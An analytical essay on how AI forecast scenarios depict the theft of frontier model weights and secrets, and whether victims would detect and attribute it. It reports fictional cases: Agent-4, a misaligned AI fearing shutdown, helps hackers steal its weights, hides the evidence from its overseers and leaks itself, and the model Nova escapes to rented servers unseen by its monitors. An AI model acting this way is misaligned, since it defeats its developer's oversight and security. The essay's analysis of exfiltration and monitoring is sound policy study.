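# Stolen AI Models in Scenarios and Fiction: Would the Victim Notice, and Could It Name the Thief?

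## What is stolen, and what it means to detect and attribute a theft

Writing about the future of artificial intelligence often includes a theft. A company in one country, usually the United States, builds the most capable AI model, and a rival state, usually China, copies it. The victim finds out, works out who did it and responds. This plot appears in forecast scenarios that narrate the coming years month by month, in strategy essays that use the theft to argue for a policy, and in novels and short stories. Much of what happens next depends on what the victim knows. A president who is sure that a rival state took the model can threaten that state, sabotage its project or bargain with it. If the president never hears of the theft, the government keeps planning around a lead (the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of another) that may have shrunk. Critics of these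 plots argue that a capable intelligence service would copy the model unseen, or in a way it could deny.

A novelist does not have to forecast anything, and an essayist can argue that theft is possible without explaining how anyone would discover it. A forecast scenario is easier to criticise because it describes one detailed path, though it does not present each step as certain. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole path has about an 11 per cent chance. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects the US government to learn of a theft within a month, but warns that many of the supplement's predictions are highly uncertain. Pointing out that the discovery might go differently is therefore a weak objection to a scenario. A critic has to argue that another course is likelier and that later events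 would change with it.

### Weights, secrets and distillation

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training on an enormous body of data gradually adjusts until the model's outputs are good. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. That much data fits on one large hard drive. Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, calls taking such a file "non-trivial but possible".

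A stolen copy is valuable because it spares the thief the cost of training the model, along with the months of research and the team. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. The thief still needs chips to run the model and needs its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, though it may be possible to work that out from the weights. Running a model is cheap compared with training one. RAND estimated that the models of the time cost under half a cent to run per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On the thief's own chips, the developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply, and the thief can retrain the model for other purposes.

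Algorithmic secrets are the methods used to build a model, including its design, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and unpublished research ideas. Toner observes that such a secret can often be stated in a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers routinely carry them in their heads from one employer to the next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of weights, compares stealing methods with stealing weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of steering a model with people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would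 still have had to train a model, but would have gained an advantage that grew with each new generation of models. Methods matter this much because they substitute for hardware. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a year's worth of secrets was equivalent to nearly a threefold increase in chips.

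Dean compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of the most useful secrets from a given month. (Dean calls the second about a million times smaller, but by these figures it is two billion times smaller.) A company can keep a weight file on a few guarded servers and restrict how much data leaves the building, but it cannot do the same with a sentence that, by Dean's estimate, about a thousand employees could reproduce from memory. Participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on thought that some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call.

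Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models; Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, uses "adversarial" only for distillation by outsiders who do it covertly or indirectly, often in breach of the developer's terms. These outsiders see only the teacher's outputs, while a developer can also train the student on the teacher's internal workings. How much ability the student picks up depends partly on how many outputs the outsider collects and how much computing power is available for training. Toner says distillation cannot yield a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own. In a joint advisory that September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA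 and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

Distillation also poses a different detection problem from copying the weights, which a thief can do without ever appearing as a customer. In distillation, the outsider sends questions to a service that the victim sells, so the traffic passes through the victim's own systems, and the difficulty is telling the outsider apart from other customers.

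### A theft that leaves everything in place

When a thief copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has the same file, product and customers as the day before. Unlike a museum that loses a painting, it has no missing object to alert it to the theft.

According to Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, investigations usually start when a computer does something it should not: a file disappears, or a printer produces gibberish. If an intrusion leaves no clue, nobody investigates it apart from routine inspections, and sometimes people notice the clues only long afterwards. Copying a model's file does not make the model misbehave, but indirect evidence can reveal the theft: a record of who read the file, an unusual amount of outgoing data, a talkative insider, a spy's report, or, months later, a rival's model that is better than it should be.

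The victim also cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Those models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, leaked publicly, so the developers were almost certain to notice, but a state that wants a model for itself has strong reasons not to publish it.

### RAND's five levels

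The difficulty of the theft depends on who attempts it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and existing access behind them, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Security level | Attack it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1 person, several days | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1 person, several weeks | up to $10,000 |
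| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, company insiders | 10 people, several months | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit awkwardly in the third row because they have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they start with access that the syndicate would have to gain.

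The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in two rows. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and that OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Stealing the world's leading AI model would be a natural candidate for that handful. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 attacks, but it describes an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 attacks.

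Dean, like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, used separate versions of the scale for weights and secrets, since a company might protect its weights at SL4 and its secrets only at SL2. Dean judged that at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic protected their weights at about SL2, and Google perhaps at SL3. If that was right, none of the three could reliably stop a routine operation by a major intelligence service.

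The scale ranks the ability to prevent a theft. The higher levels include monitoring and insider-threat programmes, but a level doesn't indicate how likely the victim is to notice a successful attack, or how soon. A company at SL3 that faces an OC5 operation should expect to lose its weights. Most of the disagreement between the scenarios and their critics is about whether the company would ever find out.

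### Four events

Stories tend to treat four events as one: theft, detection, attribution and disclosure. Detection happens when the victim learns of the theft. Attribution happens when the victim or its government concludes, with some degree of confidence, who carried it out. Disclosure happens when someone who knows tells others. Usually the developer first tells its government, which then tells the public.

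Lin writes that attributing an attack can mean identifying a machine, the person or group that operated it, or the party ultimately accountable. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. A man in Greece controls that machine. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose boss recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer who complained about the San Francisco facility. Investigators could identify both computers, and even the man, without knowing which government to blame, if any. All three kinds of attribution are somewhat uncertain, and in stories about stolen models, identifying the accountable party is nearly always the one that matters.

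Suppose an intruder gets into a developer's network and copies its model weights sixty days later, on day 0. On day 40, an engineer reviewing old network records sees that several terabytes left the company and works out that they were the weights. The dwell time, which runs from entry to discovery, is 100 days. The developer tells its government on day 45. Investigators name a foreign intelligence service as the probable sponsor on day 150, and the government announces this finding on day 200.

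Any of the later steps can be delayed or never happen. If the company had kept its records for only thirty days, the engineer would have found nothing on day 40, and perhaps nothing ever. The investigation might stop at a rented server in a third country. The government might name a culprit in a secret briefing but never in public. The order can also change. A spy inside the rival service might report on day 20 that the service has the model. The victim's government would then detect and attribute the theft in the same hour, while the developer still suspected nothing, and the government would be the one to disclose it to the company.

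The law does not close these gaps by itself. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline doesn't start until the developer notices the incident. The clause that covers the removal of model weights applies only if death or bodily injury results. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests.

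### What the victim knows

The victim passes through three states of knowledge in the timeline. From day 0 to day 39 the theft is *unknown*. From day 40 it is *known but deniable*, meaning the victim is sure that someone took the weights but cannot confidently name the sponsor. From day 150 it is *known and attributed*. A fourth state, *suspected only*, does not occur in this example. In that state the victim has signs of a theft, such as a gap in the records or a rival's sudden improvement, but cannot establish that one took place. The suspicion may be wrong, since rivals do improve by their own efforts.

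A covert theft is one that the victim does not detect during the period that matters to the story, leaving the victim in the unknown state or with only a suspicion. A deniable theft is one that the victim detects but cannot confidently attribute. American military doctrine uses these terms differently. As the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) summarises it, a "clandestine" operation hides the act, while a "covert" one hides the sponsor or lets it plausibly deny involvement. A covert theft in the ordinary sense is therefore clandestine in the Pentagon's, and a deniable theft is close to what the Pentagon calls covert.

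The parties know different things about the theft. On day 42 of the example, the developer knows of it, but the government and the public do not. By day 160, the government has identified a culprit, and the public still does not know that a theft occurred.

A victim may also know about the theft and hide it. A company may fear losing customers or hurting its share price. A government may want to keep watching the intruder, protect the source who revealed the theft, or avoid pressure to retaliate before it is ready. Such silence is fairly common in ordinary espionage. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public, though somebody had detected every one of them. AI companies have stayed silent too. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the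 company builds its technology, a case that Toner cites as a theft of algorithmic secrets. The *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. Outsiders cannot tell a theft that the victim is hiding from one that the victim has missed. The thief has the same difficulty, and Lin points out that an intruder can never be fully confident of having concealed its identity.

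## How published scenarios tell the discovery of a theft

The narrator of a scenario knows of every theft, including any that the victim misses. Readers can therefore check who notices a theft, how soon, what evidence points to a particular state, and how that knowledge affects the plot.

The best-known example is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. OpenBrain uses its models, named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on, to speed up its own research. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2. The group considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, so the theft falls just inside the more speculative part.

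### A thief who expects one chance

In "AI 2027", DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power. Chinese intelligence agencies want to steal OpenBrain's weights. Their hackers think they can do it with help from spies inside the company, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will detect the theft and tighten its security. China could steal Agent-1 now, which would speed up its research by nearly half. A later model would be worth more, but OpenBrain may have made the theft impossible by then. The Chinese leadership waits and steals Agent-2, which has roughly tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

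The Chinese planners in *AI 2027* expect a theft to be discovered, which is the only reason they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. If they expected to stay hidden, they could copy Agent-1 in 2026, come back for Agent-2, and keep copying new models for as long as their access lasted.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives its Chinese planners almost the same reasoning. In the scenario titled *Arms Race*, China's Ministry of State Security decides in the second half of 2026 to break into the servers of FrontierAI, the leading American company. It then holds off, because if the Americans discovered the theft they would harden their security and China would realistically get no second attempt. The ministry acts in 2027 because the United States is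 about to move its most advanced work into government data centres with no outside connection.

Neither story's planners consider a slower operation that might stay hidden. The AI Futures Project had the distinction in mind, though, since its technical note describes the theft as "fast but non-covert".

### Three accounts of one alarm

AI 2027 describes the discovery of the theft in a few lines of its main text. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic flags an unusual transfer. It alerts the company's leaders, who soon tell the White House. The transfer is the only evidence the main text mentions.

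The technical note on the same theft is hard to reconcile with this account. It describes quick, coordinated grabs from many servers, using the access of an employee who may be willing, coerced or unwitting. The active part takes less than two hours. The thieves disguise what they are moving, and live monitoring is either fooled or "just outright disabled". Perhaps the thieves defeated one layer of monitoring and missed another, or perhaps the Agent-1 monitor found the transfer in the records shortly after it ended. The AI Futures Project offers neither explanation. If the first is right, a slightly better-prepared thief would have got away unseen.

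Dean's supplement gives a third answer, estimating that the US government would find out within a month. This is consistent with the story's same-morning alarm, but a forecaster confident of a live alarm would be unlikely to allow a month for it. A month leaves time for an engineer to find the transfer in old records or for a spy to report it. Dean does not derive the figure. Some of the supplement's estimates draw on polls of professionals at security workshops. The polls on security levels asked whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, how hard it would be to reach SL5, and which country's AI projects were likelier to contain foreign spies, but not how soon the victim would notice a theft.

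The story moves fast enough that it matters whether Washington learns of the theft in a morning or a month. DeepCent at first struggles to run Agent-2 efficiently on its mixed and mostly older chips, but the AI Futures Project expects it to solve most of that problem within "a month or so", with the stolen model's help. If Washington took the full month that Dean allows, it would learn of the theft at about the time DeepCent had the model running well.

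In the short summary on the AI 2027 website, which omits the alarm, China steals the weights, "but the U.S. government realizes" and becomes more involved with OpenBrain as a result.

In the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, OpenBrain detects the copying within hours, but by then, in February 2027, Chinese intelligence has had the company compromised "in various ways for years". The scenario is therefore an example of fast detection only for the copying itself.

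Other scenarios say less about the discovery. In *Arms Race*, Özcan and colleagues write that the United States "quickly discovers the breach", but they don't say who found it, what revealed it or how long that took.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reuses the characters and timeline of AI 2027, but gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it. A participant in a research training programme wrote it with help from the AI 2027 team. China again steals Agent-2 in early 2027, and the scenario describes the theft only as "not subtle". The government clearly knows about it, because the White House later places military and intelligence staff in the security teams of all three companies.

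### From "a state" to China

After the alarm in AI 2027, the signs of a "nation-state-level operation" are "unmistakable". That describes the operation's size and skill, which would fit any of the handful of states that can mount one. Within the same month the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese company, so by then the government has settled on China. The AI Futures Project does not describe how the government reached that conclusion. In its technical note, the thieves hide the route by which the data travels to China, which makes them harder to identify.

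The story also has a second suspect, Russia, which tries to steal the same model at the same time but fails because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. The text does not say whether OpenBrain notices this attempt. If its investigators do notice, they have traces of two state operations in the same network and must work out which one took the file. China has the clearer motive because Russia has no notable project that could use the model, but motive alone would not rule out Russia, since it tried to steal the model anyway.

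Dean's figures suggest that an informant could fill the gap. Dean expects American intelligence to keep at least one inside the Chinese project until May 2027, three months after the theft. That person could report that DeepCent was running Agent-2, which would be better evidence than any trace on OpenBrain's network. Nobody in the scenario uses a spy to explain the first theft, but spies are expected to give warning of another. By May, with their espionage network on high alert and the data centres under close inspection, the American agencies are confident they would know in advance if China prepared a second attempt.

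In *Arms Race*, by Özcan and colleagues, the reader has to infer from the US government's response whom it blames for the theft. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, pushes further into China's AI companies. The Commerce Department prepares export controls against China, and Cyber Command starts probing Chinese research centres for weaknesses. A government that did all this would have to be sure who the culprit was. It seems less sure who helped. An insider who had worked at FrontierAI for two years assisted the theft, and the response includes background checks on every employee of the top American AI companies, covering their past finances and personal ties. Investigators who had already caught the insider might still run these checks for fear of others, but it looks more like they are still searching for the insider.

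*Compete for Control* describes no accusation over the early theft, no attempt by Beijing to deny it, and no American retaliation. DeepCent adapts the stolen model, Agent-2, and prepares to release the result as its own model, Deep-1, which is odd if it wants to hide the theft.

### A theft that nobody notices

The second theft in the same scenario is the only one in these stories that matches what the critics describe. By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which outperforms top human experts at AI research and hacking. Agent-4 has developed long-term goals that conflict with the company's, and it expects that OpenBrain may discover this and shut it down. It does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, and Chinese attempts to steal weights are common, so it lets the next attempt succeed.

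In early October, the Chinese hackers use an approach similar to the one that worked on Agent-2. This time the theft "goes entirely undetected" because Agent-4 covers the tracks, and the hackers do not know they had help.

The thief and the victim are the same in both thefts, and the method barely changes. The AI Futures Project attributes the different result to inside help from the defender's own AI. This supports the critics less than it first appears, because the intelligence service goes undetected only after the victim's security system has started helping it. The victim notices when the same service has only human helpers. The alarm in AI 2027 also depends on a loyal monitor. That monitor is Agent-1 in February 2027, but by September Agent-4 has taken over monitoring network traffic.

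The theft is nearly discovered several times in the rest of the scenario. In October a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's doubts about Agent-4, and the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. The companies must hand over complete memory banks and output logs. This could have exposed the theft, but Agent-4 has already removed the evidence of its part in it. The results are ambiguous. The President decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders it shut down, but neither the US government nor OpenBrain knows that China has a copy.

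In early November, American intelligence notices that DeepCent has a model far better than the one it had less than two months before. China is now ahead for the first time. Washington does not know what caused the improvement. The President responds only to the improvement itself, using emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to the competitor that makes Elara-3.

On 5 November Agent-4 arranges for its own weights to appear on public websites worldwide. From then on, a copy of Agent-4 in a Chinese data centre can't prove a theft, since anyone could have downloaded it. The AI Futures Project doesn't discuss this side effect. The United States develops a way to recognise Agent-4's "fingerprint" in other countries' data centres, but a match would show only who was running the model, not when or how they got it.

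The last opportunity to discover the October theft comes in December, when Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, now renamed Deep-2, contact Elara-3 to propose a deal. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House. American officials now know that the two AIs are partners, and they might have asked how they met. The narrative continues for decades, to the settling of other galaxies, but no one in Washington ever learns of the theft.

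The scenario's author presents these events as the most likely course. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who helped choose the events, broadly agree that they are at least plausible. The group that wrote the same-morning alarm therefore also considers an undetected theft plausible if an AI helps hide it.

In *Diplomacy*, another of the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, FrontierAI's model Nova escapes with no state involved. It copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts earning money through scams. The models that oversee Nova fail to detect the escape, and the company is slow to react. Researchers at a digital forensics non-profit raise the alarm after they recognise Nova's writing style in several scam campaigns. They have samples to compare because the copies write to strangers. A state that kept a stolen model inside a closed data centre would not provide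 such samples.

### Secrets leak for years

In AI 2027, the theft of model weights sets off an alarm, but most of the Chinese espionage in the story is less noticeable. The AI Futures Project assumes that China has kept up with OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years and has sometimes stolen code, because stealing either is much easier than stealing weights and much harder to detect. Russian spies also routinely steal secrets from American companies. Dean estimates that in 2024 about five of the roughly 1,000 people with access to the leading American company's secrets, or 0.5 per cent, are passing them to China. This rate is based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. The share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026, or about twenty of the roughly 2,000 people who then have access.

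After the weights are stolen, the government requires security clearances and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some staff, but one spy keeps reporting to Beijing through the spring and early summer of 2027. The spy is not a Chinese national, and the AI Futures Project does not say whether the motive is blackmail, sympathy, or a mistaken belief that the secrets are going to somebody else. Wiretaps on employees expose the spy in August. By then China has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

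A similar leak comes to light by accident in one of the two endings of *Diplomacy*. In the early 2030s, a country outside the international AI treaty tries to steal weights from a licensed company and fails. The investigation finds that someone had blackmailed two of the company's researchers into sharing important algorithmic insights. Özcan and colleagues do not say how long this had gone on. Without the failed attempt, the company might not have discovered the leak.

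### A race with no discovery scene

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024), an essay series by a former OpenAI researcher, argues for much stronger security at AI companies. In its worst case, China steals a model that can automate AI research just before that research accelerates sharply. China would immediately use the copy to speed up its own work, and any American lead would vanish. The theft "would immediately put us in an existential race", in which the United States would also have to hurry and take risks with safety.

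China could do its part of this without anyone noticing. But a government speeds up in response to a rival it believes is close, so for the American part, Washington would have to learn of the theft, or at least of China's sudden progress. The essay never describes this happening. The case for better security doesn't depend on Washington finding out, since losing the lead would be harmful either way.

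The real examples in Situational Awareness make immediate discovery look less certain. One is a Google employee accused of taking AI code for use in China. The indictment describes a simple trick that helped the employee "evade immediate detection", and in Aschenbrenner's view the employee was caught only because of later carelessness, such as promptly starting prominent companies in China. Aschenbrenner also says that state hackers find dozens of unknown software flaws a year, which take seven years on average to detect. The essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose stated assumption is that American AI labs are "fully penetrated" and that China covertly downloads their research and code every night.

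### What a government does once it knows

In *AI 2027*, the discovery leads to retaliation and closer government control of OpenBrain. The government in *Arms Race* is just as hostile, but when the theft is detected and attributed, senior intelligence and security officials choose "a calculated silence" and keep it from the public.

One month later the United States bars European manufacturers of chip-making equipment from selling tools or spare parts to China. The European Union, which had no warning, is furious, and in the quarrel that follows the President of the European Commission hints in public at the existence of the secret American AI programme. The response to the theft therefore draws public attention even though the theft itself has not been disclosed. The covert retaliation comes later, in February 2028, when an American cyberattack cuts off much of the power to China's main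 AI site and sets the project back by a month. By then, in Özcan and colleagues' account, China has caught up with the United States and slipped somewhat behind again.

The Chinese leaders also worry that the Americans may have tampered with the stolen models, so they keep the models out of military systems and use them to help train new ones. In *Compete for Control*, DeepCent's staff take a similar precaution with Agent-4 by telling their own AI to watch for American trickery.

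### Does "usually detected" hold?

| Story | What the thief takes | Who notices, and when | What points to a state | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, February 2027 | Weights of Agent-2 | An AI monitor, the same morning (Dean: the government, within a month) | Signs of a state operation; no stated link to China | Cyberattacks on DeepCent; government staff join OpenBrain's security team |
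| AI 2027, for years until August 2027 | Algorithmic secrets, some code | Wiretaps expose the last spy | Not stated | Tighter vetting and surveillance |
| *Compete for Control*, early 2027 | Weights of Agent-2 | Not stated; the theft is "not subtle" | Not stated | Government staff join three companies' security teams |
| *Compete for Control*, October 2027 | Weights of Agent-4 | Nobody | Nothing; Washington sees only the rival's sudden progress | Pools computing power |
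| Özcan and colleagues, *Arms Race*, 2027 | Weights of several models | The US government, "quickly" | Not stated | Public silence, covert retaliation, export controls |
| Özcan and colleagues, *Diplomacy*, early 2030s | Algorithmic secrets; the attempt on weights fails | Investigators, after the failed attempt | Not stated; the country has no name | Suspends new licences, tightens security |
| Situational Awareness, hypothetical | Weights of an automated researcher | Not stated | China, by assumption | Joins a race |

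AI 2027, *Compete for Control* and *Arms Race* together describe four completed thefts of model weights by a state. The victim soon notices three of them, and the exception depends on an AI betraying its owner. By contrast, in both stories that narrate a theft of algorithmic secrets, the thieves succeed before anyone notices.

Four cases are a very small sample, and they are not independent. The AI Futures Project published three of them, and the early theft in *Compete for Control* repeats the one in AI 2027. *Arms Race* came out three months after AI 2027 and closely resembles it. Both have an American secret known to a core group of about 200 people, a merger of China's AI companies, and a new Chinese research zone beside a giant power station. None of the four comes from a novel or a short story, so the count does not cover fiction.

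The AI Futures Project's more recent scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), does not add to the count. It makes a recommendation and does not claim to predict. The outline in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) includes no theft and centres on a deal under which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. The plan does assume another kind of successful concealment, in which China hides about 1.5 per cent of its AI chips from the inspectors and uses them to train a dangerous military AI. Its timetable is designed so that the deal would survive this.

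The claim that thefts are usually attributed has less support. The American government acts against China in two of the three detected thefts of weights, but the reader never learns what evidence convinced it. None of these stories contains a deniable theft of weights.

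## The case that a theft would be noticed and blamed quickly

The scenarios mostly describe a quick discovery without arguing for it. The arguments appear in their footnotes, in a reply to a reader on a web forum, and in what AI developers and security researchers have written about protecting weights. Together, these arguments are stronger than the scenarios' few lines about an early-morning alarm suggest.

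### A large file and a narrow exit

A model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers to customers are mostly text and take up very little space. A developer can therefore keep serving customers while capping how much data leaves the building, and the cap limits any thief, however skilled. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, gives the example of a data centre that only 10 gigabytes can leave, so nobody can steal more than that from it, whatever the method.

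Some developers already limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which announced stricter safeguards for a new model in May 2025, describes such limits. Unusual traffic is a sign of possible theft, and security software can then block it. Anthropic expects the limits to become so low that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the company's network. The argument from the size of the weights is attractive because it still applies once an intruder is inside.

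A cap on outgoing data must be low to slow a theft much. The data centre in *AI 2027* can send out roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so Agent-2, a file of about three terabytes, could in principle leave in half a minute. After Agent-2 is stolen, OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections. Data centres that train a model together have to keep exchanging its weights, so OpenBrain keeps those links open and adds monitoring and encryption to them. The AI Futures Project estimates that by May 2027 a similar theft of Agent-3, a ten-terabyte file, would take more than three months, which implies a rate of no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second.

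OpenBrain might have had such limits earlier. Dean says the main challenge in reaching SL3 for weights is restricting the fast connections out of data centres, and OpenBrain has supposedly reached SL3 before the theft. The scenario may therefore make the theft too easy.

A tight cap also inconveniences customers, but *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial remedy. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress its legitimate output and then lower the cap further. But Dean expects the weight file to shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December as algorithms improve, which would halve the time a theft takes under the same cap. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards to stop non-state attackers, and warned that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

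### AI monitors

Someone still has to notice the odd transfer. Human analysts can read only a fraction of a large company's network records, but copies of an AI model can read far more, at any hour. In Dean's forecast the defender also has the better AI, so thieves who used AI to hide their tracks would have a stronger AI looking for them. Dean measures hacking ability by a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, counted in the hours a top team of five people would need. At the end of 2026, OpenBrain's best model has a horizon of five hours and DeepCent's has two. A year later, the figures are 200,000 hours and 4,000.

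Developers can make a theft easier to detect by making normal traffic more predictable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message that leaves a server running the model to match an incoming request. A transfer started from inside would have no matching request. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also recommends logging and tools that detect outgoing weights. It adds that a patient customer might extract approximate weights, or details of a model's architecture, through ordinary queries.

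Security professionals are less sure that any of this would lead to a quick discovery than the scenario implies. A footnote in the scenario's own supplement shows that Dean based his one-month estimate on a January 2025 workshop poll of only ten people. They considered a state theft of leading American weights in 2027 and put the chance that the US government would find out in under a month at 46.9 per cent. Dean raised this slightly because officials in the scenario are watching the companies closely, and so he expected discovery within the month. At another workshop two months earlier, 21 of 27 participants had agreed that a state would most likely steal such weights before 2030.

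### Who could use a stolen model

Once the victim knows of the theft, its government can start with a short list of suspects. The thief needed the skill to break in and, on this view, enough chips to make the theft worthwhile, and few states have both. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short overview of possible motives, Banerjee argues that Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee also assumes that only countries already racing to build human-level AI would buy stolen weights.

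China's record makes it the first suspect. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, prepared for a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) recalls the Chinese Titan Rain attacks on the American government and its defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009.

The list of suspects is short only if the thief wants to speed up its own AI research or sell a competing service. Banerjee mentions other uses, including mass surveillance and weapons development, which may need far fewer chips. A state could also steal the weights to sell them, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts they would be worth that much. If China were the buyer, Washington could correctly identify China as running the model but wrongly blame it for the theft.

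### Spies in the rival's project

The victim may learn of the theft without seeing any sign of it on its own network. A stolen model is useful to a rival only if the rival's engineers adapt and run it, and any of those engineers might be talking to a foreign intelligence service.

Dean estimates that at the end of 2025, about ten of the 1,000 people with access to DeepCent's important secrets are passing them to the United States. That falls to three of 400 a year later, one of 300 in April 2027, and none by August. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, so on these figures the United States has between one and three people who might hear about it, and would have none if the theft happened that autumn.

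The workshop participants' estimates were more pessimistic than Dean's for early 2027. They imagined a Chinese government project with 200 top researchers, selected to keep spies out. They put the chance that at least one was a foreign spy or was acting under coercion at 31.7 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for an equivalent American project. Intercepted messages could make up for a missing informant, but China's project in AI 2027 is moving onto a closed site with few outside connections, which makes interception harder too.

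### A thief in a hurry

*AI 2027* describes the theft of Agent-2 as fast and non-covert without saying why the thieves accept being seen, but the surrounding events suggest that waiting would have set China back. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, while Dean estimates that DeepCent's own AI speeds up its research by half. If DeepCent could use Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain does, China would lose about a month and a half of ordinary progress for every month it waited. A three-month operation begun in February would also have delivered an outdated model, because OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March.

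China suffers little from being exposed. By February, 40 per cent of its AI computing power is at one heavily protected site, and the American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage there. Both sides reposition military forces around Taiwan, which is dangerous, but DeepCent keeps the model.

Dean reasons differently about sabotage. Both countries at first try to keep their sabotage covert, because a hidden fault can delay a rival for weeks or months, and they become more blatant later. This is compatible with Dean's view of theft, because sabotage tends to stop working once the victim finds it, whereas a copied file still works after the theft is discovered. An intelligence service could therefore value secrecy highly in general and still rush a theft, although critics doubt that it would have to choose between speed and secrecy.

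### Why China steals only one model

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers discuss such forecasts, a reader called it naive to think that China could take the weights only once or twice. The reader argued that the scenario's China is determined and rich, has insiders at OpenBrain and already understands how the models were built, and that China could also distil the models from their outputs.

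Romeo Dean, who posts there as romeo, conceded that it was "very plausible" that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and called the choice to stop at one theft "a toss up". Dean recalled two main reasons for it. After the first theft, OpenBrain and the national security agencies could quickly and with little effort make another one harder, in particular by making it take longer to prepare. And China is only two to three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra effort. Dean added that the team was unsure of its assumption that the two countries' sabotage efforts would roughly cancel out. If attackers had the advantage, sabotage could slow both projects and change the story considerably.

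I find the second reason much weaker than the first.

By August 2027 China is two months behind, but OpenBrain's AIs are multiplying the speed of its algorithmic research by 25, up from 10 in June. Two months at those speeds equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, so China is far behind in ability, and some Chinese officials in the story suggest trying harder to steal the weights again. They hold back because the copying would take three months, half the time between Agent-3 and Agent-4.

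The first reason depends on OpenBrain noticing the theft, which is why it tightens its security so sharply. If the theft had gone unnoticed, OpenBrain would still have improved its defences as its models became more valuable, but without the emergency measures or the military and intelligence staff. The story therefore has only one theft because OpenBrain noticed it. Banerjee writes that thieves might have only "one chance" because companies would tighten security afterwards, but that many chances would be no surprise "because security is hard".

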